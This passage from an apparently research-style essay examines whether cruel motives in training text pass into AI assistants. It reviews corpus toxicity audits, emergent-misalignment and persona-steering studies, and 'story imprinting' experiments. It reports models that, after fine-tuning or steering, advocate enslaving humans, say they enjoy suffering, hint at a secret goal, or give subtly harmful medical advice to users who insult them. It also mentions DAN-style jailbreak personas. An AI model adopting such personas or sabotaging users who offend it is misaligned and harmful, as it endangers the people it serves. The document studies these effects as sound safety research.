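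A more serious difficulty is that much of the evidence comes from perpetrators, whose wish to appear decent can distort the record. Before the policemen of Battalion 101 carried out their first massacre, at Józefów in July 1942, their commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of roughly 500 stepped forward at once. Browning explained the others' participation mainly by conformity, deference to authority and a wish not to look weak. But he noted that German law treated a killing as murder if it had a base motive such as racial hatred, so a policeman who admitted to hating Jews would have made his legal position much worse. Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same interrogations in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), but he discounted the self-serving parts and concluded that the men killed because they believed Jews deserved to die.

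Sadism appears in these files too. Browning describes a lieutenant who drank heavily before a massacre at Łomazy. He made elderly Jewish men crawl naked in front of the grave while his subordinates beat them with clubs, though the killing did not require it. Records people made for their friends, such as the lynching postcards, also suggest more pleasure in cruelty than courtroom statements do. The experiments by Buckels and colleagues suggest that some ordinary people will hurt others even when they have nothing to avenge.

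The written record probably overstates sadism when victims and thriller writers describe cruel people, and understates it when cruel people describe themselves. Victims and thriller writers have reason to exaggerate it, and a victim who sees the suffering usually can't tell a genuine wish for it from what *Understanding Sadism* calls merely "sadistic-looking preferences". Cruel people have reason to present their motive as vengeance for a real wrong, which is much more respectable than pleasure. As a result, the sadists in a language model's training text mostly appear in the third person, while the people who say "I" are more likely to have a grievance. If a model learned to speak as a cruel person, we should therefore expect it to sound wronged more often than gleeful. This is only an inference, but one could test it.

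### How much hateful and violent text there is

Nobody has measured cruelty in a corpus directly. Audits of hateful, violent and sexual text are the nearest substitute, and their results depend heavily on what the auditors count.

*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) is an early audit of 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in many corpora. Three detectors flagged 4.0, 5.2 and 6.4 per cent of the pages as hate speech, but they flagged different kinds of content. One found racial slurs, another also found debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages flagged by the third were pornography with violence against ethnic groups. The highest figure counts pages with at least three terms from a list of hateful expressions. Requiring only one term would raise it to 17.8 per cent, and requiring ten would lower it to 1.2 per cent.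 About 2.4 per cent of pages contained at least one term from a list drawn from adult websites.

Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, to distinguish pages that promote harm from pages that discuss it. They labelled a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb (the last two are filtered collections of web text). Pages that promoted hatred or violence made up 0.2 per cent of Common Crawl and 0.3 per cent of the other two. Pages that discussed hatred or violence, for example in news reports or histories, were roughly six to twelve times as common, making up 1.2 per cent of Common Crawl, 2.8 per cent of C4 and 3.5 per cent of FineWeb. Pages with sexual content classed as harmful made up 2.2 per cent of Common Crawl and under 1 per cent of the filtered collections.

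These labels contain many errors. On a test set of 491 expert-labelled pages, about a quarter of the pages the model flagged as promoting hatred or violence promoted neither, and the model missed nearly four in ten of the pages that did. It had particular trouble with pages that report someone's hateful words without endorsing them. We can't use these error rates to correct the percentages, because only 43 of the test pages promoted hatred or violence and the test set had a much higher share of harmful pages than the web.

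Nikolaev and Mattheis used a stricter standard. They had four language models search their 200,000 documents for any that met at least one of three definitions of extremism. The models flagged between 390 and 1,262 documents. Another model rechecked the results, and Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, closely read 30 of the documents that remained. Ten contained extremist narratives, including two that called openly for violence, and six more were hate speech. Others were news articles, or political arguments that she could not interpret without knowing the local context. Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that about one document in 2,000 contains extremist or hateful speech. Even if this estimate is ten times too high, Dolma would have hundreds of thousands of such documents. They think it is more likely to be too low, because they had no good way to check what the models had missed.

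Automatic classifiers can also make a corpus look much worse than it is. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), a safety classifier gave 4.7 per cent of documents from Dolma 3, a newer corpus, a harm score of 3 or more out of 5, and gave 1 per cent the top score, "severe". When Claude Opus 4.6 rated 975 of the "severe" documents again, it agreed with the label for about 2.7 per cent of them and considered 61 per cent benign. The false alarms included website registration records, chemical safety sheets and source code. If Claude's ratings are right, the severe documents the classifier found make up 0.027 per cent of the corpus, or about one in 3,700. But the audit covered only documents that scored 3 or more, so it doesn't show how many harmful documents the classifier missed.

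These audits put the share of hateful text anywhere from about 0.05 per cent to 6 per cent. Some of this hundredfold range reflects real differences between raw and filtered corpora, but most of it probably comes from differences in what each audit counted. Other published figures are not estimates of prevalence. For example, *Apertus* (2025), which describes an openly documented model, reports removing the 5 per cent of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. This rule would remove 5 per cent of any collection, however little toxic text it contained.

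Counting documents may understate how much of a training corpus is toxic. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a Hindi corpus from which the developers set aside 498,892 of 83.6 million documents as highly toxic. These made up 0.6 per cent of the documents but 1.7 per cent of the tokens, because they were on average nearly three times as long as the rest.

Hostile writing is also concentrated in particular places. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), human readers marked 1.8 per cent of sampled posts from general AI forums as toxic, and an automatic detector flagged 3.1 per cent. In forums where people take sides over AI, the average rate was around a quarter. Older books and newspapers may differ from the web. In *The German Commons* (2025), a collection of openly licensed German writing, 14 per cent of sampled paragraphs had at least some toxicity in the violence category.

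### What nobody has counted

None of these audits breaks down its results by who is speaking, whether they approve of the cruelty and why they say it happened. The toxicity classifier in *Common Corpus* (2025), for example, has one category for graphic violence, threats and incitement, so a survivor's description of a beating could receive the same label as a threat to beat someone. Maini and colleagues count phrases such as "torture for fun" and "burn alive", but a prosecutor is as likely to use these phrases as a torturer is. The categories in *Towards Safer Pretraining* include hatred, crime and self-harm, but not revenge.

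Polite cruelty is especially easy for filters to miss. In tests by Maini and colleagues, a profanity checker caught fewer than one in ten of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had rated unsafe. Poe's narrator is courteous to his victim almost to the end, and Tom's lie about his car contains no offensive words. Better classifiers would catch the murder in Poe's story, but they would probably all score a story like Tom's as perfectly safe.

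We can therefore be confident of part of the first premise, that cruel text exists and that some writers explain their motives. We don't know how much of the corpus expresses a cruel motive in the first person, and nobody seems to have tried to find out. Such text could be rare and still amount to a lot. If only one document in 100,000 contained it, Dolma would have about 50,000 such documents, but we would expect to find only two in a sample of 200,000.

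Researchers could avoid small samples by searching a whole corpus. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built an index of 1.5 terabytes of text in four languages that can find a phrase in under two seconds. A researcher could use a tool like this to find every page that contains "I wanted him to suffer", but would still have to read the pages to tell confessions from passages in novels, and would miss everyone who had put it another way.

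## How a trained model represents human malice

The second premise of the argument is that models learn to represent cruel motives. Searching the corpus can't test this, because finding a torturer's confession there doesn't show what a model learned from it. Researchers have to examine the internals of a trained model, and most of their evidence comes from models that became malicious after training on data that seemed unrelated to malice.

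### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with insecure code. The resulting model advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on matters unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they discovered this by accident. This was the first known case of emergent misalignment.

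In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with answers that were correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. They then fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on one set of answers and asked it 44 other questions. When they asked a copy trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers showed no such change. Copies trained on subtle errors became slightly more misaligned than those trained on obvious ones.

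A model can become malicious without any bad answers in its training text to copy. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, by rewarding it whenever its own answers were wrong. The reward was only a number, but this model became malicious too. In its reasoning, it sometimes named the character it was playing, such as a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues suggest that a reward with so little information was enough because the model already had a representation of malice to draw on.

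Their definition of misalignment covers much more than cruelty. An answer counts as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or if it promotes something illegal or unethical, such as robbing a bank for the money.

### Finding a feature and testing it

At each word of a text, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to a recognisable concept or style. Wang and colleagues looked for features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each list by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million directions, of which only 64 could be active at once. They built it from the activity of GPT-4o's base model on pretraining documents, so its directions correspond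 to concepts the model had before it became an assistant.

They then looked for the features that distinguished GPT-4o from its malicious copies.

1. They gave the original and the copies the same 44 questions and measured the average activity of every feature in each model.
2. They subtracted the original's averages from the copies' averages, and kept 1,000 features whose activity had grown most.
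3. They added each of these features to the activity of the original GPT-4o to see whether it became malicious. They also subtracted the most effective ones from the malicious copies to see whether the copies improved.

The third step is steering. If *h* is the model's activity at some word and *d* is the feature's direction, steering replaces *h* with *h* + *αd*, where *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* subtracts the feature. Steering helps to distinguish features that cause malice from those that only accompany it. If malicious models used more exclamation marks, a feature for exclamation marks would pass the second step, but adding it to a well-behaved model would only make it sound excited. Steering too hard turns any model's answers into nonsense, so Wang and colleagues used the greatest strength at which at most a tenth of the answers were incoherent.

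The table lists the ten features that steered GPT-4o's misalignment most strongly.

| Feature | What it responds to | Some of the words closest to it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | killing, attackers, executions |
| Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless or unethical schemes | mission, preferably |
| Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic reported speech | fake, pretend |
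| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic dialogue | idiot, scheme |
| "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense | misuse, dishonest |
| Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises | punish, sinister |
| Fiction and narration | Text of mixed genres | liberated, rescued |
| Understatement | Stories that play down what happens | harmless, casually |
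| Scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and other experiences | pathetic, dreadful |
| First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue in the first person | relish, joy |

### The toxic persona

The first feature in the table had the strongest effect. On web pages, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. One of its top examples is a transcript of two German airmen of the Second World War joking about their favourite attacks. One fondly describes firing at mansions on a mountainside and seeing the windows rattle. The transcript shows how people talk about their cruelty among friends, when they don't have to defend it. Other top examples are a mock history in which Texas enslaves German prisoners of war and a report on an award for the year's most sexist remarks. The feature therefore covers offensive talk in general, not only pleasure in harm.

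Wang and colleagues think one of GPT-4o's internal features represents a whole character with consistent traits, and they have good evidence that this character matters to misalignment. The feature's activity separated every misaligned copy of the model they examined from every well-behaved one. It also rose when only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, even though the model's answers to the 44 test questions still showed no misalignment.

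When Wang and colleagues added the feature to the original GPT-4o, the model became better at predicting the bad advice in all of their datasets and worse at predicting almost all of the good advice. This may be why fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the feature, since training reinforces whatever improves prediction. The result supports the persona selection model's explanation of emergent misalignment.

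When GPT-4o was steered with the feature, the character in its answers wished for unlimited control over the lives of all people. It said it would go back in time to enslave and execute more of North America's native population, because that would make it a fortune. Most of the harm in these monstrous answers is a means to wealth or power. This character might accept the fortune without the killing, which a sadist would refuse.

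The sarcastic features are harder to explain as malice. The top examples for sarcastic advice include a mock guide for executives who want a hostile workplace, written by someone who plainly disapproves of them. But a model trained to give terrible advice could do so by imitating either someone who means it or someone who is joking, and a user who follows the advice suffers the same harm. Some behaviour that researchers count as malicious may therefore come from text whose writers were making fun of malice.

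### From features back to web pages

Wang and colleagues looked at a limited number of examples for each feature. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically for the kinds of text that might have produced such features. They used four publicly downloadable models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. By the standards of late 2026, these models are small and GPT-4o is old.

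Researchers fine-tuned some copies of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and others on good advice in the same field. Comparing the copies filtered out changes caused only by the subject matter. After training on harmful advice, between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a chatbot out of its rules), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

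Vetter and colleagues then picked 126 features whose descriptions sounded relevant and added them to the well-behaved copies. Twenty-five of them caused misalignment. The most powerful, in Gemma 3, made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, far more than fine-tuning had, but it was exceptional. In the other three models, the average selected feature reached only 2 to 5 per cent at its most effective steering strength. Randomly chosen features reached 0.2 per cent at most, so steering alone does not explain even these small effects.

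To see what text such features respond to, the researchers ran 23 of them over a million web documents, divided equally among 24 topics, and ranked the documents by each feature's average activity. Recurring themes included fictional villains and other sinister characters, as well as domination, which covered first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who presented their violence as self-defence. Features for sarcasm responded to a mocking tone on almost any subject. Most of the top documents were blogs and opinion pieces about politics or morality, or descriptions of characters on fan websites.

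A feature in Llama responds to descriptions of how abusers manipulate and control their partners, and victims may well have written these descriptions. Arditi and Chen (2025) had found the same feature earlier, in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, and report that it responds to educational discussions of abuse as well as to explicit depictions. When they steered Llama with it and asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model said it would isolate disobedient people from their friends and tell anyone who disagreed that it was their own fault. A page that warns readers how abusers isolate their victims also explains how to do it, so a model might learn something about how to bear a grudge from Ruth's account of that morning as well as from Tom's.

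But a document that activates a feature didn't necessarily help to create it, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't have the four models' real training text, so they searched a public corpus that is probably similar. They could not afford to test the link directly by adding or removing such documents during pretraining and checking whether the feature still forms.

### Why the human-written documents failed

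Vetter and colleagues had the resources for a weaker test, fine-tuning models on the documents they had found. For three of the features, they selected promising documents from the top 50,000 and had a language model write a question that each document could plausibly answer. In one version, GPT-4o-mini only tidied up the human-written text. In the other, it used the document as inspiration for a new question and answer. They also ran both versions with random documents. The table gives the results for Gemma 3, trained on 1,000 examples with the same settings each time.

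| Training text | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Selected documents, written by people | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Random documents, written by people | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Synthetic answers based on selected documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic answers based on random documents | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The human-written text mostly made Gemma 3 incoherent, while the synthetic answers made it misaligned but left it fairly coherent. The synthetic answers also made other models misaligned. After Gemma 2 was trained on answers based on Gemma 3's documents, 10.8 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Across four comparisons in the two Gemma models, 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on synthetic answers based on selected documents, against 2.3 per cent for random documents, so the format can't explain the whole effect.

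That difference is less secure than its p-value of under 0.001 would suggest, because each comparison rests on repeated answers to the same eight questions from a single training run, and only one of the four was significant by itself. Vetter and colleagues also scored the selected documents for harmful content, but apparently didn't filter the random ones this way. The result shows that harmful documents are more effective than random ones at producing misalignment, but not how much the features helped to find them.

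Wang and colleagues had also failed to produce emergent misalignment with human-written text when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code from public projects and on people's wrong answers to maths problems. As long as the model stayed coherent, under 1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona was barely active. Models were less incoherent when GPT-4o had first reworded the training text very slightly. Training on prose unlike a model's own therefore seems to make the model incoherent before it can change the model's character.

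These failures count against the simplest version of the argument, that a model becomes cruel just because it was trained on cruel text. They tell us much less about pretraining, where a model learns from a villain's speech as part of a novel, surrounded by billions of other documents. In these experiments, by contrast, a finished assistant had to learn to reply to a question with a web page. Vetter and colleagues offer an interpretation that fits both results, in which the villain is already in the model and fine-tuning ties it to the assistant's role. Synthetic answers do this well because they look like something an assistant would write. If so, human-written text could matter a great deal as the source of the character, even though fine-tuning on it is a poor way to bring the character out.

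### Cruel people or evil chatbots

Some of these features concern AI, which favours the rival account that malice comes from stories about evil machines. A common kind of jailbreak asks the chatbot to play an unrestricted character, such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), so text of this kind is all about badly behaved AI. The table gives results for four features in Gemma 3. The last column shows the result when Vetter and colleagues subtracted each feature from the copy trained on harmful medical advice. Without steering, that copy gave misaligned answers 35 per cent of the time.

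| Feature | Misaligned answers when added to a well-behaved copy | Misaligned answers when subtracted from the misaligned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 5.4% |
| Killing, retaliation and justified lethal force | 12.5% | 23.3% |
| Affairs, jealousy and betrayal | 8.8% | 29.2% |
| AI and science-fiction dystopias | 4.4% | 4.2% |

Adding the science-fiction feature did very little, but subtracting it removed most of the misalignment, and none of the other Gemma 3 features did better on medical advice. Some part of how the model represents AI seems to have helped sustain its bad behaviour. The feature closest to vengeance in the study was the one for killing and retaliation, which has "revenge" among its closest words. Subtracting it helped only moderately, but this is weak evidence about vengeance because the model had no one to take revenge on in the questions. To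 find out whether a model has a vengeful feature that affects its behaviour, researchers would need to include prompts that insult the model.

The "jailbreak persona" feature is less specific to AI than its name suggests. Another language model chose the name from examples of text that activate the feature. When Vetter and colleagues ran the feature over their million web documents, it picked out fictional villains more clearly than any other feature did. The words closest to it include "sinister", "sadistic" and "murderous", which people used to describe one another long before chatbots existed.

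GPT-4o's toxic persona feature has the same dual role. It responds to the joking airmen, and also to a prompt that asks for a career counsellor with no regard for ethics or the law. It was also tested on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary requests. When a jailbreak that asks for a new character was compared with an ordinary request, both picked at random, the feature responded more strongly to the jailbreak 96% of the time. The same feature seems to represent both nasty people and nasty chatbots, so it is difficult to attribute it to either source alone.

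Persona vectors provide more evidence of this overlap. They are directions that researchers construct for a trait they have chosen in advance, using a method that Chen and colleagues developed in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how it works. Prompt a model to behave in an evil way and record its average activity while it writes. Do the same with prompts for harmless behaviour, and subtract the second average from the first:

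*v* = (average activity when evil) − (average activity when harmless)

Adding *v* to the model's activity should then make it more evil, without any instruction to be so.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this to OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from many points in pretraining. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex, who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue the story. They could extract a working evil vector within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. It may form even sooner, but earlier versions could not write well enough for the method to work. Humour, by comparison, had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The researchers think evil emerges early because it is simple and common online.

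They then added the early vectors to the finished OLMo assistant, and it became more evil too. The direction that makes Alex cruel in a story is therefore close enough to the one that makes an assistant cruel to its users to substitute for it. However, steering forces the assistant in that direction, so the result doesn't show that the assistant would ever become cruel without steering.

### One trait or several

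If malice is a single trait in a model, anything that strengthens one form of it should strengthen the rest. But a developer might remove one form without changing the others if they are separate traits.

Some evidence suggests that models represent malice as a single trait. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites research in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction. But a direction found by subtracting good answers from bad ones will also include any other differences between them. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) constructs such a direction from 50 pairs of answers and warns that it may also reflect their content or style.

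The evil vector has this problem too, and its definition is very broad, covering harm, manipulation, deception and cruelty. In an example from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, someone finds a neighbour's lost wallet, and the evil advice is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty, since the neighbour should have been more careful. This advice is greedy and contemptuous, but someone could give it without wanting the neighbour to suffer.

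Human personality tests give a better idea of which traits go together. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on questionnaires for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The training examples contained only strong agreement or disagreement with the statements, chosen to give the highest possible score for one trait. The shortest set had 36 items. They then tested the models with a different questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5.

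When Lulla and colleagues trained models on Machiavellianism, the models' average score for that trait rose from 2.73 to 4.22. Their psychopathy score rose even more, from 2.16 to 3.86. Their self-reported pleasure at other people's pain was also much higher, although the training was about manipulation. In moral dilemmas where the harm served no greater good, their answers endorsed the harm 54 per cent of the time, up from 22 per cent before training. Whichever trait the training targeted, the models scored highest on Machiavellianism afterwards, but that had also been their highest score before training.

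These results resemble D, the general factor that some psychologists think underlies all dark traits in people. They also support the idea that human text is a source of cruelty in models, since the questionnaires were written for people and are not about machines. But a model that has learned to agree with cynical statements may just keep agreeing with similar ones. The training also made the models worse at following instructions and inclined to give very short answers. And a model that scores high for enjoying others' pain has only claimed to enjoy it.

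Steering experiments suggest that a model can show one of these traits without the others. When Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona to GPT-4o, it recommended more crimes but made no more factual errors. Adding their feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Copies trained on insecure code were also more likely to talk about control or invade people's privacy, while copies trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. In Gemma 2, three features produced different bad answers to the same prompt: a demand for worship, a set of rules for men and women, and a call to a common struggle.

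Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, come closest to testing for sadism, spite and vengeance. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer 140 questionnaire items, first as a ruthless manipulator and then as a kind person, and picked the three features that differed most, which they labelled manipulation and control, disregard for social expectations, and acting without consequences. Adding all three raised the model's score for enjoying others' suffering from 1.25 to 2.33 out of 5, and its readiness to retaliate for a public insult from 2.0 to 3.4. Its ability to recognise other people's emotions fell only slightly. When they added the features one at a time, the manipulation feature increased exploitation but not aggression, while the feature for acting without consequences increased aggression slightly. No single feature increased retaliation nearly as much as all three together.

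Berg and Lulla also found that the features had no effect on lying, and conclude that exploitation and deception are separate inside the model. The evidence for this is weak. In their main deception test, the model's answers didn't change even when they told it to be a deeply Machiavellian person, so the test may be unable to detect deception. Their headline effect size of 10.62 is also misleading, because it divides the change in the model's behaviour by the variation between runs, and five runs of the same model hardly vary. The change itself was from 1.38 to 2.15 on a five-point scale.

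The researchers found that features they had chosen by searching for words such as "narcissistic" changed how the model described itself, but not what it chose to do in their test scenarios. A feature with a sinister label may therefore do no more than make a model talk about the subject.

The warning applies to the only feature that anyone seems to have identified with sadism. Arditi and Chen found it in Qwen 2.5 7B, where it responds to descriptions of torture and cruelty. A separate feature in the same model responds to fictional villains such as Sauron, the dark lord in *The Lord of the Rings*. When Arditi and Chen steered Qwen with the torture feature and asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it said that it enjoyed making people suffer and watching them die. No other result comes as close to showing an intrinsic wish for suffering. But they give only one example, and in it the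 model also denies any intention to harm anyone. Steering with a feature for torture scenes would probably make a model talk about torture even if the feature didn't represent a motive.

A model seems to have both a general representation of a bad character, which most kinds of bad training strengthen, and narrower features that determine what sort of bad character it is. This mixture fits the evidence better than either part alone. Psychologists have reached a similar compromise about people. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different explanation, in which harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its characters apart. The model would then behave badly in many ways because its characters are confused, not because a bad one has become dominant. To test which explanation is right, the paper proposes repeating the harmful training while making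 the model preserve the differences in how its characters answer questionnaires.

Nobody seems to have published a feature or persona vector for spite or vengeance, though research in this area moves so quickly that one could easily exist. The second premise is therefore well supported for cruel characters, but much less so for the motives that distinguish them. Researchers could fill the gap by writing several hundred stories like Tom's, in which one person refuses to help another, and varying only the reason. Subtracting a model's average activity on the indifferent refusals from its average on the vengeful ones would give a vector for vengeance, and they could make vectors for spite and sadism the same way.

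They could then steer an assistant with each vector and check whether it relents under the conditions that would make Tom relent if he had that motive. If all three vectors produced the same behaviour, that would suggest the model has learned what malicious people are like without learning to tell their motives apart.

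## Whether the traits of human characters pass to an AI assistant

The third premise of the argument is that motives can pass from the human characters in training text to the Assistant. The argument needs this premise because a model could understand vengeance perfectly and never take revenge, just as a crime novelist may never poison anyone. An obvious objection is that the Assistant is an AI, which the model learns early in post-training. Text about AIs should therefore be the best guide to how the Assistant would respond to an insult, and stories about humans with grudges should be irrelevant.

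### Whether an AI takes after people

Models sometimes borrow from fictional AIs. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4, about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and had the model finish the sentence. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, which is the AI's goal in a well-known thought experiment about machines taking over the world. It is hard to see how Anthropic's post-training could have encouraged this.

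But models also pick up traits from people, not just from computers in science fiction. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how close the Assistant is to other characters. They told three openly available models to play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, and averaged each model's internal activity as it answered questions in each role. They did the same while the model answered as itself. The roles closest to the default Assistant included generalist, interpreter and teacher. In two of the three models, fool, narcissist and zealot were among the furthest away, and so was the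 trait "petty".

Lu and colleagues subtract the average of all the roles from the default Assistant and call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A similar direction exists in base models, where it mainly brings out helpful kinds of people, such as consultants and coaches. So the Assistant, though called an AI, seems to be modeled largely on human professionals.

The distance from pettiness is only partly reassuring, because Lu and colleagues used questions such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A person can answer that graciously and still retaliate when someone insults them.

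### Helpers who turn on people who insult them

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes the most direct test so far of whether this kind of retaliation can pass from people to the Assistant. Story imprinting happens when an assistant takes on traits of characters in the stories it was fine-tuned on. The researchers had the model Kimi-K2 write thousands of short stories in which one person asks another for advice about something ordinary, such as a trip or a parenting decision. In the benign stories, both people are polite throughout. In the sabotage stories, the person asking for help suddenly swears at the helper and expresses contempt, with at least one sentence in capitals. The helper stays calm and friendly, but from then on gives subtly harmful advice. All the characters are human, and the insults never mention robots or machines.

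The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 stories each. Some copies got no sabotage stories, some got 100 (1.7 per cent) and some got 2,000. Each training example was a request for a story followed by the story, so the model never practised giving harmful advice to a user.

Another copy of GPT-4.1 then played a user who wanted help with one of twelve problems, such as adjusting an insulin dose or dealing with a circuit breaker that keeps tripping. Some users were polite for all five turns, while others insulted the Assistant once. None of the stories involved medical, financial or legal advice. After training on 100 sabotage stories, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Without any sabotage stories, the rate with rude users was under 1 per cent.

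Harmful advice after an insult could be appeasement instead of retaliation. In one conversation, the Assistant gives careful advice about a circuit breaker, but after the user's insult it recommends bypassing the breaker. It might have taken the insult as a rejection of its advice and reversed the advice to placate the user. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test with fixed messages. The user first mentions a detail about themselves, such as a serious reaction to the painkiller naproxen. Later the user insults the Assistant's writing style and asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a headache. Ibuprofen is related to naproxen and could cause another reaction. The user shows no preference, so the Assistant cannot placate them by choosing the dangerous option.

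The table shows how often rude users received harmful advice in both tests. Kimi-K2.6, a newer version of the model that wrote the stories, went through the same training. The ranges cover the four questions in the stricter test.

| Sabotage stories out of 6,000 | GPT-4.1, free conversation | GPT-4.1, fixed messages | Kimi-K2.6, free conversation | Kimi-K2.6, fixed messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
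| No fine-tuning | 0.3% | Near zero | 2.6% | Near zero |
| 0 | 0.9% | Near zero | 5.0% | Up to 12.6% |
| 100 | 16% | Near zero | 18.6% | 3.2–21.5% |
| 2,000 | At least 27.5% | 8.4–64.4% | 59.9% | 12.8–53.1% |

After training on 2,000 sabotage stories, both models harmed rude users even when they had no reason to placate them, so the trait clearly passed from the human characters to the Assistant. The claim that 100 stories are enough has weaker support, because GPT-4.1 almost never gave harmful advice in the stricter test after training on that number. Either much of the 16 per cent was appeasement, or the trait was too weak to appear unless something in the conversation prompted it.

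The figure of 1.7 per cent also makes retaliation look rarer in the training text than it was. Nobody insults the helper in the benign stories, so every helper who was insulted took revenge. In ordinary writing, many people who are insulted do not retaliate. A more representative imitation of the corpus would include patient helpers as well as vengeful ones, and might produce much less sabotage.

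### Attitudes that a story only hints at

A person in a story often shows what they feel without saying it, as Tom does when he glances at his car keys. The researchers tested whether an attitude shown this way could also pass to the Assistant. They wrote stories about a helper who gives good advice on both spreadsheets and emotional troubles, but whose body language suggests a preference for one of them. One helper's fingers rest on the keyboard like a pianist's. Another helper stops mid-keystroke when someone mentions a spreadsheet function. Two other models checked the stories, and the researchers threw out any whose narrator stated the preference outright.

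They then asked Kimi-K2.6 to choose between pairs of tasks. It chose the spreadsheet task 66 per cent of the time after training on stories about people who seem to like spreadsheets, and 16 per cent after stories about people who seem to dislike them. The figure was 43 per cent after neutral stories and 36 per cent without any fine-tuning. The preference also spread to subjects the stories never mentioned. After the stories about liking spreadsheets, the model chose logic puzzles over comforting films and books 61 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent after the stories about disliking them.

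The same method worked for Latin and botany, and on GPT-4.1. However, neutral stories also turned GPT-4.1 strongly against spreadsheets, and the cause was not investigated. Fine-tuning on almost any story may change a model's preferences somewhat, so the informative comparison is between models trained on stories that differ only in the helper's attitude.

In these stories, the helpers give good advice whatever they feel about the task. The model must therefore have learned something about the person behind the advice, which it then expressed through an explicit choice, something no character had made. If dislike of a spreadsheet can pass to the Assistant this way, dislike of a person might too, and a filter for violent words would not flag the story. But a preference between Latin and botany is probably much easier to change, because post-training gives an assistant little reason to favour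 either subject, whereas it strongly discourages ill will towards users.

### The affinity effect

A corpus contains far more characters than an assistant could resemble. To find out which characters influence it most, the researchers wrote stories about two contrasting kinds of character who react differently to the same thing. When someone says "don't", for example, helpful characters start talking about bees and dismissive characters start talking about crows. Because the choice of animal is arbitrary, an Assistant that brings up bees when a user says "don't" has probably learned this from the helpful characters.

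The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories with helpful characters and 4,000 with dismissive ones. They repeated the experiment with the animals swapped, in case bees were easier to learn. The Assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 per cent. When both kinds of character were polite but one gave help and the other asked for it, the rates were closer, at roughly 30 and 20 per cent. The researchers call this the affinity effect, meaning that traits pass more readily from characters who resemble the Assistant.

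To test whether models copy only nice people, the researchers told the fine-tuned model to be dismissive, and it switched to the dismissive characters' animal. It had learned both habits, and which one appeared depended on the character it was playing. The researchers found a similar pattern in a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, so the effect doesn't depend on the training that turns a model into an assistant.

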